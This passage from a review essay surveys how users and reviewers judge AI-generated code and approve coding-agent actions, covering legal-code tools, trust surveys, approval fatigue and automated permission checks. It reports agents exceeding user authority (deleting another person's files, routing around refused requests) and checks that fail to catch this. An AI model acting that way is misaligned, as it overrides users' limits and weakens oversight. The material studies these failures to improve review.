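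Software can find gaps in the law. A one-month period that starts on January 31 could end on February 28 or March 1, and a family's benefit may depend on which. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala can check whether rounding the date up or down affects a result. If it does, a lawyer has to look for a ruling or an interpretation that settles which way to round, and the programmer can then write that rule into the code.

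Tools can generate far more test cases than a lawyer could check. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that produced hundreds of thousands of different test cases for Catala versions of French and US laws in under seven hours of computing time, but leaves adapting the tool for lawyers to future work. Comparing the results with those of an existing calculator is quicker than having a lawyer check them, but it can't reveal a misreading that both programs share. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier projects, including Catala, and finds that none tested its rules against independent records of real outcomes under successive versions of the law.

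France's public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Most projects that turn law into code are still pilots, and they concentrate on areas with firm rules, such as taxes and benefit eligibility. A law that depends on whether someone acted "reasonably" gives a programmer far fewer definite rules to encode.

### Turning a published standard into a parser

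Experts in network formats have already written down their knowledge in published standards. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) turns these standards into verified parsers, which are programs that read incoming data. It uses three GPT-4 agents. One writes the 3D code, one coordinates the work, and one, called the "domain expert", has a copy of the standard.

The tests relied on human judgement. The researchers used Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, to label test messages as valid or invalid. 3DGen succeeded on only nine of the 20 formats when judged by those labels. For the other 11, Wireshark had accepted messages that broke the standard. The standard for the GRE format, for instance, requires the version number to be zero, but Wireshark allowed other numbers. Two of the researchers read the standards and corrected the labels by hand. 3DGen then had at least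 one passing specification for every format.

The figure of 20 formats thus depends on people deciding what the standards mean. Some of those decisions were debatable. The standard for RTP, a format for audio and video, contains the sentence "The version defined by this specification is two". The researchers admit that this isn't a strong requirement, but they relabelled messages with other version numbers as invalid, which agreed with what 3DGen had generated. Correcting tests after seeing the generated answer risks biasing them towards that answer, and someone outside the project would have been a better judge.

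3DGen can also compare specifications that pass all the tests. Like PICK, it looks for an input that one accepts and another rejects. For seven of the eight formats with more than one passing specification, at least two differed. For ARP, which links network addresses to devices, one of the three passing specifications allowed extra data at the end of a message. The standard mentions no such data, but the tests missed the mistake because none of them included any. A network engineer could settle this by answering one question about ARP, without reading any 3D.

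The researchers also had handwritten 3D specifications for seven of the formats, and 3DGen exposed errors in three of them. In two other comparisons the generated version was at fault, because it agreed with Wireshark but left out a requirement the human author had included. The proof that comes with each parser can't catch such errors. If someone writes `UINT16` where the format needs `UINT16BE`, the parser follows the specification but reads two bytes in the wrong order, turning 1,460 into 46,085.

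### Criteria that change during grading

Rules, plans and legal interpretations all require experts to know at least part of what they want before they see any results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out what they want by looking at results. They built EvalGen, a tool for checking the outputs of a prompt that someone will use many times. The user grades some outputs as good or bad while GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several automatic checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as prompts for a model that grades the outputs.

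EvalGen then chooses the checks that agree best with the grades. Suppose the user has graded 15 outputs and marked five as bad. A check that fails four of the five bad outputs has 80% coverage. If it also fails one of the ten good outputs, its false failure rate is 10%. EvalGen picks the check with the highest coverage among those with a false failure rate of at most 20%.

Nine practitioners used it on a prompt that extracted names from tweets. All nine could code, so their expertise was more in this kind of work than in the subject. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be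 proper nouns.

A specification written before the grading would have been wrong for these people by the end of it. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and argue that nobody can settle all the criteria in advance. Gulwani and colleagues similarly observed users discovering their intent while working with a synthesizer. But a changed criterion isn't always a better one. Moving from "all" to "most" may mean that the users understood the task better, or that they had got used to the model's mistakes, which would be a serious problem in a tax program. Recording why someone changed a criterion would help, as would grading the earlier outputs again, which several participants wanted to do.

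Grades also can't repair a check that tests for the wrong thing. Participants agreed that the outputs should contain no hashtags, but one wanted `#Nike` left out altogether, while another wanted it to appear as "Nike". Both got a check that looked for the `#` character. This suited the second person, but grading couldn't have fixed it for the first, because every version EvalGen had generated used the same interpretation. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

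### What the programmer still does

Merigoux and colleagues want a programmer to write Catala while lawyers watch and review, because they think good code takes engineering skill. *Eiger* (2022), which describes a system for turning regulations into programs, also recommends pairing engineers with experts rather than training experts to code. Language models weaken the argument for pairing, since they can now do much of the writing, but they don't remove the programmer's other job in these sessions, which is to ask what happens when two exceptions apply or a month has no 31st day.

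The systems that didn't include a programmer tended to fail on technical problems. The soccer players couldn't find out why a program was stuck or add a curved run to the software, and NeuroSync's users had to deal with bugs inside a step. A programmer could have fixed these problems without knowing much about soccer or linguistics. Experts may therefore need a programmer only occasionally, but the tool has to make clear when they need one.

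## What users say they need before trusting generated code

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of over 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, but scepticism about the output also grew (Computing, *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools*). Several research teams have asked developers what would settle their doubts. The answers show what developers feel is missing, but getting it won't necessarily help them tell good code from bad.

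### Other people's experience

For *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 developers who followed online discussions of AI coding tools, in the summer of 2022, soon after Copilot's general release. The developers wanted to see someone use a tool on a realistic project, including the failures, with enough detail about the setup to try it themselves. One had read a post claiming that a tool called Tabnine wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file, but found that it mostly just completed lines, and stopped using it.

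When judging a particular piece of generated code, developers missed the signals they were used to on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and readers can see votes, objections and the author's record. One developer said two comments from security specialists might matter more than a thousand votes.

The researchers then showed mock-ups to 11 other developers. In one, a pop-up showed that Copilot had suggested similar code to 578 people in the organisation and that 52% had accepted it without editing. Others showed votes, users' job titles and short videos of people working with a suggestion. Participants thought this information would help most in an unfamiliar language, but they disagreed about how to use the numbers. One said a high acceptance rate would be a good sign that the code was safe. Another said other people's choices had nothing to do with their own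 code, where a bug would be "like 100 percent fail for me".

The second developer has the better argument, because Mozannar and colleagues' study showed that acceptance is a poor measure of quality. The mock-up also gave the share of accepted code that later passed tests, which is more informative. But even that figure doesn't show whether someone who wants duplicates removed needs [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4].

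### Designs for judging suggestions

In the same summer, a team with some of the same members interviewed 17 developers at one large technology company. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these developers had no good way to tell the tool what they wanted and few signals for judging what it produced. One had spent half an hour finding an extra bracket. Another said it took three good suggestions to build trust and one bad one to lose it.

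The team turned these complaints into three groups of designs and showed them to 12 other developers as animated slides.

| Design | What developers liked | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard of the user's own statistics, such as acceptance rate | It could correct their expectations of the tool | The numbers were hard to interpret, and employers might use them to judge staff |
| Confidence ratings for a suggestion and its tokens, and a rating of the model's familiarity with the file | They would know where to look more closely | People might accept highly rated code without thinking, or reject good code with a low rating |
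| A panel for setting the tool's role and limits, and sliders for choosing which code it should draw on | The tool would be more predictable | Adjusting the settings could take more time than it saved |

Some of the worries are about what a rating means. One developer said that a suggestion with 20% confidence could still be "a win" if it needed changes to only five lines. Wang and colleagues write that the dashboard "proved to be effective" in helping developers form accurate expectations. That claim is too strong, because nobody used the dashboard and the researchers say elsewhere that they didn't set out to measure whether any design worked.

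Newer design work deals with agents that change many files at once. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with 17 practitioners, who wrote down 64 challenges and voted on which groups of challenges were dangerous. Trust got 12 of the 17 votes. The resulting prototype leads the reviewer from an overview of the change to single files and then to pieces of code, and it shows risk ratings for files and lines.

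In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the prototype to reduce their review effort. They had watched an animation of it, and about a third had attended the earlier workshops, so this is weak evidence that it would. (The researchers had to discard another 54 responses that appeared to come from language models.)

The most common specific complaints in the workshops were broken code and code that didn't match what the developer meant. The researchers set these aside as problems to solve when the model generates the code. That seems a mistake for mismatched code, since a model can't always know what the developer meant. A line that looks low-risk can still implement the wrong rule, and the review may be the last chance to notice.

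### What reviewers want from a pull request

The developers in the 2022 interviews were mostly deciding what to put in their own code, but someone reviewing a pull request may be judging code that a stranger asked an agent to write. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-authored pull requests. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least 10, and about half had reviewed more than 40.

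Each person answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and ones generated mainly by AI. For human-authored changes, 52.7% said their initial trust was high or very high, compared with 15.5% for AI-authored ones. Of the respondents, 64.9% rated their trust lower for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones, 24.3% rated it the same for both and 10.9% rated it higher for AI-authored changes. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes.

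The table gives some of the other answers. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Question | Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most often convinces you to approve? | Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| | Being able to reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| What do you do if some doubt remains? | Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
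| | Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| | Block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| How do you check difficult logic? | Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| | Rewrite some or all of it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| | Ask the author or prompter to clarify | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| What would you like to receive at the start? | A clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
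| | A summary of what AI generated and what people edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| | A statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

The question about remaining doubt was about code that was "probably not wrong" but the reviewer couldn't verify in time. So the 43.9% who would block it would be delaying code they thought was probably fine. That may be sensible for a payment system, but elsewhere it could be under-reliance.

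Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-authored changes, but less likely to treat passing tests as enough for approval. Rahman and colleagues consider these findings consistent because a test can help someone investigate a change without justifying its approval. It's harder to explain why more people relied on their own reasoning for AI-authored changes while fewer said they simulated the logic in their heads (46.2% versus 56.4%). They may have been reasoning from what they saw when they ran the code, or describing a standard they don't always meet.

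In response to an open question about what made AI-authored changes harder to approve, 158 of 225 people described them as harder. The most common reason, given by 40.5% of the 158, was that the code might not fit the project's context or the rules of its subject. Another 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

The questionnaire probably exaggerated some of the contrasts. Each question about human-authored changes came just before its AI-authored counterpart on the same page, which invites people to give different answers. Respondents may also have had larger or riskier changes in mind when answering about AI. And they were describing their own behavior, which could differ from what they do with a queue of changes waiting.

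### Who can answer for the evidence

Rahman and colleagues argue that reviewing AI-authored changes is a problem of "evidence ownership", meaning that someone has to be able to say why the evidence for a change is good. Suppose an agent writes the shop owner's discount program so that orders of exactly $100 get the discount, and then writes a test that checks for this. The passing test shows only that the code does what the agent assumed. It would also show that the rule is right if someone had asked the shop owner about that case and could vouch for the answer.

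Reviewers can often rely on what they know about a human author, whose track record influenced the trust of 77.9% of respondents. For AI-authored changes, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who wrote the prompt, and only 32.3% considered the reputation of the tool. But reviewers were less inclined to ask the person who wrote the prompt for clarification than they were to ask a human author, perhaps because someone can submit an AI-authored change without understanding it.

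Few people in the survey wanted a named maintainer for a change, whether a human (13.8%) or AI (12.6%) had written it. But twice as many wanted the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" when AI had written it. Reviewers seem to want someone who understands the code, and they can't tell that from a name alone.

Anyone can sign such a statement without checking anything, and Rahman and colleagues agree that a declaration isn't enough. They want the person submitting the change to say what they personally checked, what evidence supports it and which questions are still open, so a reviewer can challenge a specific claim.

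*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that AI authorship alone didn't lead respondents to reject a change. They were willing to spend time on an AI-authored change if it was limited in scope, came with reasons specific to the project and with checks beyond the automatic ones, and had a responsive person behind it who would maintain the code afterwards. Hora and Robbes, whose work the paper cites, found that 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects already had AI policies. About half of these policies required people to disclose AI use, and about three-quarters required human involvement.

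### Building the search and the interface together

Some features that users ask for are hard to build because they affect how the synthesizer searches. In Peleg and colleagues' trial, developers liked being able to keep or ban parts of a program, but the trial used a mock synthesizer, and the team then struggled to build a real one. In *Program Synthesis Co-Design*, Peleg (2023) concludes from this that researchers should develop the search algorithm and the interface together, testing each change to one against the other, because a design that looks finished for one may be impossible for the other.

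The failure came from a standard shortcut. When several pieces of code give the same results on the user's examples, a synthesizer that builds programs from small pieces can save a lot of time by keeping only one of them. Suppose a user wants the middle item of a list. They give two examples, [3,6,9] → 6 and [3,3,3] → 3, and require the program to contain `input.length / 2`.

| Piece | Value for [3,6,9] | Value for [3,3,3] | In the required expression? |
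|---|---|---|---|
| `input[0]` (the first item) | 3 | 3 | No |
| `input.length` (the number of items) | 3 | 3 | Yes |

`input[0]` and `input.length` give the same values on the examples, so if the search finds `input[0]` first, it discards `input.length`. This does no harm when the user provides only examples, because replacing `input.length` with `input[0]` doesn't change any program's results on them. But the search can no longer build `input.length / 2`, so it will never find a program that meets the user's full request. The user did nothing wrong and would have no way of knowing why the tool had failed.

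The team's later tool, RESL, also compares the last column before discarding a piece, so it keeps both. Once the researchers worked out when this kind of comparison was safe, they could also offer new instructions, such as requiring or banning a type of data in the middle of a calculation.

Sometimes the interface has to change instead. SnipPy, another of Peleg's projects, shows a program's values in a table and lets the user type the outputs they want. At first it treated only changed values as examples. A user who wanted to remove minus signs could change −5 to 5 but could not confirm that 3 should stay 3, so a program that reverses every sign would also fit that example. The researchers therefore let users mark an existing value as correct.

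RESL took almost two years to design and build, SnipPy took two months, and LooPy took about four months. LooPy extended SnipPy to more kinds of loop and was the first project to use co-design from the start. Peleg takes these times as support for co-design, but the projects differed in difficulty, and LooPy could reuse ideas from SnipPy. The comparison also covers only researchers' time, so it doesn't show that people are better at judging programs generated by co-designed tools.

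### How wishes differ between groups

It's hard to compare groups of users because few studies were designed to do so. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) reviews 88 user studies of language models in programming. In 27 of them, researchers mixed people of different skill levels without checking whether skill affected performance. The review classifies people as novices or experts by their familiarity with the programming task, so it has no separate category for domain experts who can't code, such as tax lawyers.

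Newer programmers seem to rely more on other people for guidance. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study thought a senior developer's decision to accept a suggestion could sway a beginner, and one young programmer learned about the licensing problems of generated code only from an online debate. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study thought ready-made settings would help people who didn't know what the options meant.

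Novices may also see less need for safeguards. In a survey of 105 developers, Kudriavtseva and colleagues found that novices tended to feel AI tools made them better at writing secure code, while advanced developers tended to feel the tools made them worse. More experienced developers also trusted the security of generated code less. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, by contrast, experience didn't significantly predict whether respondents trusted AI-authored changes less than human-authored ones. The surveys asked about different things, so both results could be true.

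There is also some evidence from behaviour. Cynthia and colleagues (2026) found that peripheral developers, who are less involved in a project, were more likely than core developers to merge agents' changes without running the automatic checks. Peripheral developers aren't necessarily novices, since some are experienced programmers who rarely work on that project.

We know what domain experts want mostly from remarks they made while trying particular tools. The marketers Virk and Liu studied asked for charts and forecasts instead of technical error measures, and some therapists were concerned about how generated software monitored patients. Both groups were asking to see the program's effects in terms of their own work. Programmers also ask how the code came about and who will maintain it, which matters less to someone who has never seen the codebase. But nobody seems to have asked programmers,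 novices and domain experts the same questions, so this contrast may partly reflect what researchers chose to ask.

### Whether the requested aids improve decisions

Researchers have tested only some of the things that users ask for, and the results are mostly disappointing.

| Request | Effect in trials |
|---|---|
| Seeing the formulas in PICK | No significant effect on accuracy |
| Commenting on parts of a program | Faster rounds, but no significant saving in total time |
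| Highlights where the model is unsure | No measurable benefit, though highlights of likely edits saved time |
| A label saying that AI wrote the code | Mixed |
| Votes and usage statistics | Apparently untested |
| Risk ratings for files | Apparently untested, though users expect to save effort |
| A summary of generated and edited parts | Apparently untested |
| A statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | Apparently untested |

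After trying the highlights, participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study wanted explanations of why the tool had marked a piece of code, and control over how much it marked.

The evidence on whether it helps to label code as AI-written differs by task. In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants fixed more bugs when they knew that Copilot had written the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the label helped only because people searched and checked more. Rahman and colleagues describe a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling it as human or AI work had no detectable effect on their decisions.

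*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports a similar result. Participants each reviewed four pieces of code, two of them labelled as written with AI help. The AI label didn't bias their reviews, but the stated seniority of the code's author did, even though the researchers had assigned it at random. Reviewers ask to know who wrote or accepted a piece of code, but there is reason to be cautious about showing them, because this information can influence them when it has no bearing on quality.

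Singh and colleagues also found that people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, so simpler changes might help more than labels. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 57.7% said that a change's size affected their trust in AI-authored work. A trial would still have to show that splitting a large change into smaller ones leads to better decisions, because a reviewer could approve every piece and miss a problem in how the pieces fit together.

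The aid with the most promising results is having users judge test cases, though few request it by name. Programmers who judged two of TiCoder's tests before choosing a program were right about twice as often as those who judged none. Similarly, most reviewers in the survey said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would convince them. A tool could find those cases in a pull request and prompt the reviewer to say what should happen in each one before showing what the code does. The reviewer would then have evidence that didn't depend on the agent's assumptions, although a reviewer who didn't know the shop owner's rule would still have to ask.

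Rahman and colleagues propose experiments that compare a label alone with a fuller package of evidence, measuring the defects reviewers find, their confidence and the time they take. Such experiments should include both sound and faulty changes, to measure also whether reviewers trust sound changes too little.

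## How approval holds up when coding agents ask for it often

A person who works with a coding agent may have to approve dozens of requests before there is a pull request to review. The agent may present a plan before it starts, ask permission to run individual commands while it works, and then hand over the finished change.

| Request | What the person usually sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
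| Plan | The intended steps, in words | How the code will carry out each step, and whether the agent will keep to the plan |
| Single command | The command itself, often on one line | What the command will do to files, data or other systems |
| Finished change | A diff, which shows the lines added and removed, often with a summary and test results | What the user meant, and anything the agent should have changed but didn't |

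According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and diffs carry the most information, but most approval prompts in real products are about single commands and show only the raw text. The text of even a short command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. In 31 of the reports, the user had approved a prompt that contained too little information, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

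Sometimes a command doesn't contain the information a person needs to judge it, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines. An agent might ask to read a customer list, and an hour later ask to upload a file. Each request looks reasonable on its own, but together they could send the list outside the company.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may well read the plans and approve the prompts without reading them, but these percentages don't prove it.

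Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. Here is how four imaginary reviewers would score:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 10 |
| Stops every bad request and 20 harmless ones | 97% | 10 |
| Rejects 30 requests at random | 97% | 0.3 on average |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

The second reviewer is careful and the third isn't reading, yet both approve 97% of requests. The rejection rate for plans is just as hard to interpret. People may pay more attention to plans, which describe the task in words they know, or plans may be wrong more often than commands. To measure attention, someone has to plant a request known to be bad and see which reviewers reject it.

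### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

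| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own feature, and published the results when it made that feature the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted file. A developer whose own database was at risk might have checked more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked in this trial, so the comparison measures over-reliance but not under-reliance. It doesn't say whether the dangerous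 prompt appeared at a random point in the session, either. If it didn't, some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obvious, and far from what people say about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" cancelled out the time the agent saved.

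This loss of attention is called approval fatigue, and it means that asking more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500. Suppose an agent attempts three dangerous commands in a day. The first guard sends two of them for approval, and the person, who still has time to read, stops both. The second sends all three, but if a person facing 500 requests stops only 5% of dangerous commands, they will stop an average of 0.15 of the three.

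### When the person isn't a programmer

People may do better when a prompt describes consequences they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

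| How people gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Decided only what a model passed on to them | 10 | 54% |
| Set standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% |

The last group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything people had requested, but only 10 of 35 people chose it for private data. All three groups felt about equally in control.

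The 60% isn't directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because Yan's prompts were in plain English and there were only 18 of them. Some of the approvals were also sensible. When the assistant wanted to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of those who approved every action agreed, probably because they didn't mind. Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't improve people's decisions, so cutting the number may help only when there are enough prompts to tire people out.

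### Reviewing finished changes

At the end of the process, reviewers get fewer requests but have much more to read. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). While 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. In addition, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written.

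The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up. But independent data from one software company show similar pressure on reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, which it reached in the tenth month.

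| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes of similar size. He et al. think these changes were waiting in a queue, since they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

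Despite the thinner review, the company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are mildly reassuring, but the measures can miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Few companies have better figures, as only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reach production.

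Open-source data are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, but many of those projects may review few changes of any kind. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the paper's counts imply that a human reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% on people's changes.

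Researchers also disagree about the trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), reports that the effect of experience remains after allowing for the date and the size of the change.

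Yu and colleagues think this is probably a sign of habituation, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting their code as closely. But apart from comments saying the review is done, someone who approves a change has less to comment on, so fewer comments may partly result from more approvals. Yu and colleagues also had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

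*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. If those reviews count as independent, ag一ent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones, and if they don't, they get less.

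### Asking less often and sorting by risk

One response is to let the agent run commands freely in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. People then approve only the plan and the result. This removes most of the prompts if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the code will follow it, as the errors in the repeated eye-disease analysis showed.

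Refusals can be ambiguous too. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still working within the limits. An agent needs to be told whether a refusal rules out one command or the whole approach.

If agents ask for approval less often, each request shouldn't cover a larger change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Destefanis and colleagues, who found that larger changes by agents met more friction in review and were less likely to be merged. A reviewer can more easily decide how refunds should work than review a 2,000-line diff.

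Reviewers can also spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. With a colleague's code, they often know which parts the author tends to rush. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that a model's code looks equally confident throughout. Heander and colleagues' prototype includes risk ratings for this reason. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need more scrutiny.

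CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structures and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. This rule is a sensible place to start because it depends on what the code affects, not on how suspicious it looks. The shop owner's discount might depend on a single character, but it would still go to someone responsible for payments. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also say whether an action can be undone, since deleting a file with a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy.

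### Automated checks and rules nobody stated

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a language model that allows or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those actions.

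In an early test, the system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of three agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent tries to delete another person's files, and the permission check allows it.

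During these tasks, the checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. For 132 of these 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared nowhere in the request or in the output of its commands. The researchers then added the missing rules, such as "only files owned by alex", and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Agent | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With rules | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With rules |
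|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules reduced both kinds of error, but using a stronger model didn't reliably help. The percentages for Claude Code are rough because they come from only 24 unauthorised actions. They don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because that trial used obviously dangerous commands, while the unauthorised actions were wrong only because they broke a rule that nobody had stated. A person who knew the rule and was still reading the prompts could have stopped these actions.

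AI reviewers of finished code have a similar weakness. In experiments with planted bugs described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. For bugs that depended on knowledge of a particular field, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. All five reviews of a function that interpolated rates by the wrong method flagged that the data might be unsorted but described the method as correct.

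A second AI reviewer may not help if it misses the same defects as the AI that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) couldn't measure how often this happens, because its data don't show which models were involved or which defects the code actually contained. It proposes planting known defects in code and comparing how well reviewers from the same model family as the code's author and reviewers from other families find them.

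### Agreeing on a specification first

If the missing information is what the user wants, the user can supply it before the agent starts. In a specification-first workflow, the user and the agent write down the required behaviour, the user corrects and approves it, and the agent then plans, codes and tests against it. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. For the shop owner's discount, a short version might be:

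```
Behaviour:  A single order of $100 or more gets the discount.
            Shipping and sales tax don't count towards the $100.
Examples:   $100 of goods                -> discount
            $95 of goods, $10 shipping   -> no discount
Scope:      Change only the checkout code and its tests.
            Don't change customer records.
```

The shop owner can check the first four lines without reading code. The examples can become tests that don't depend on the agent's assumptions, and an automated check can enforce the scope. A reviewer can then compare the finished change with a page that someone has already approved.

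The best evidence for this comes from the last part of Yang and colleagues' experiment. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules included, they attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. But the researchers derived those rules from the correct answers. A user writing them beforehand would probably forget some, and Yan's participants often put off the decision even when the interface prompted them for it directly. Users may also change their minds once they see results, as people grading outputs with EvalGen did. The specification therefore has to be easy to revise, and any revision is worth approving too.

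### Which approvals to keep

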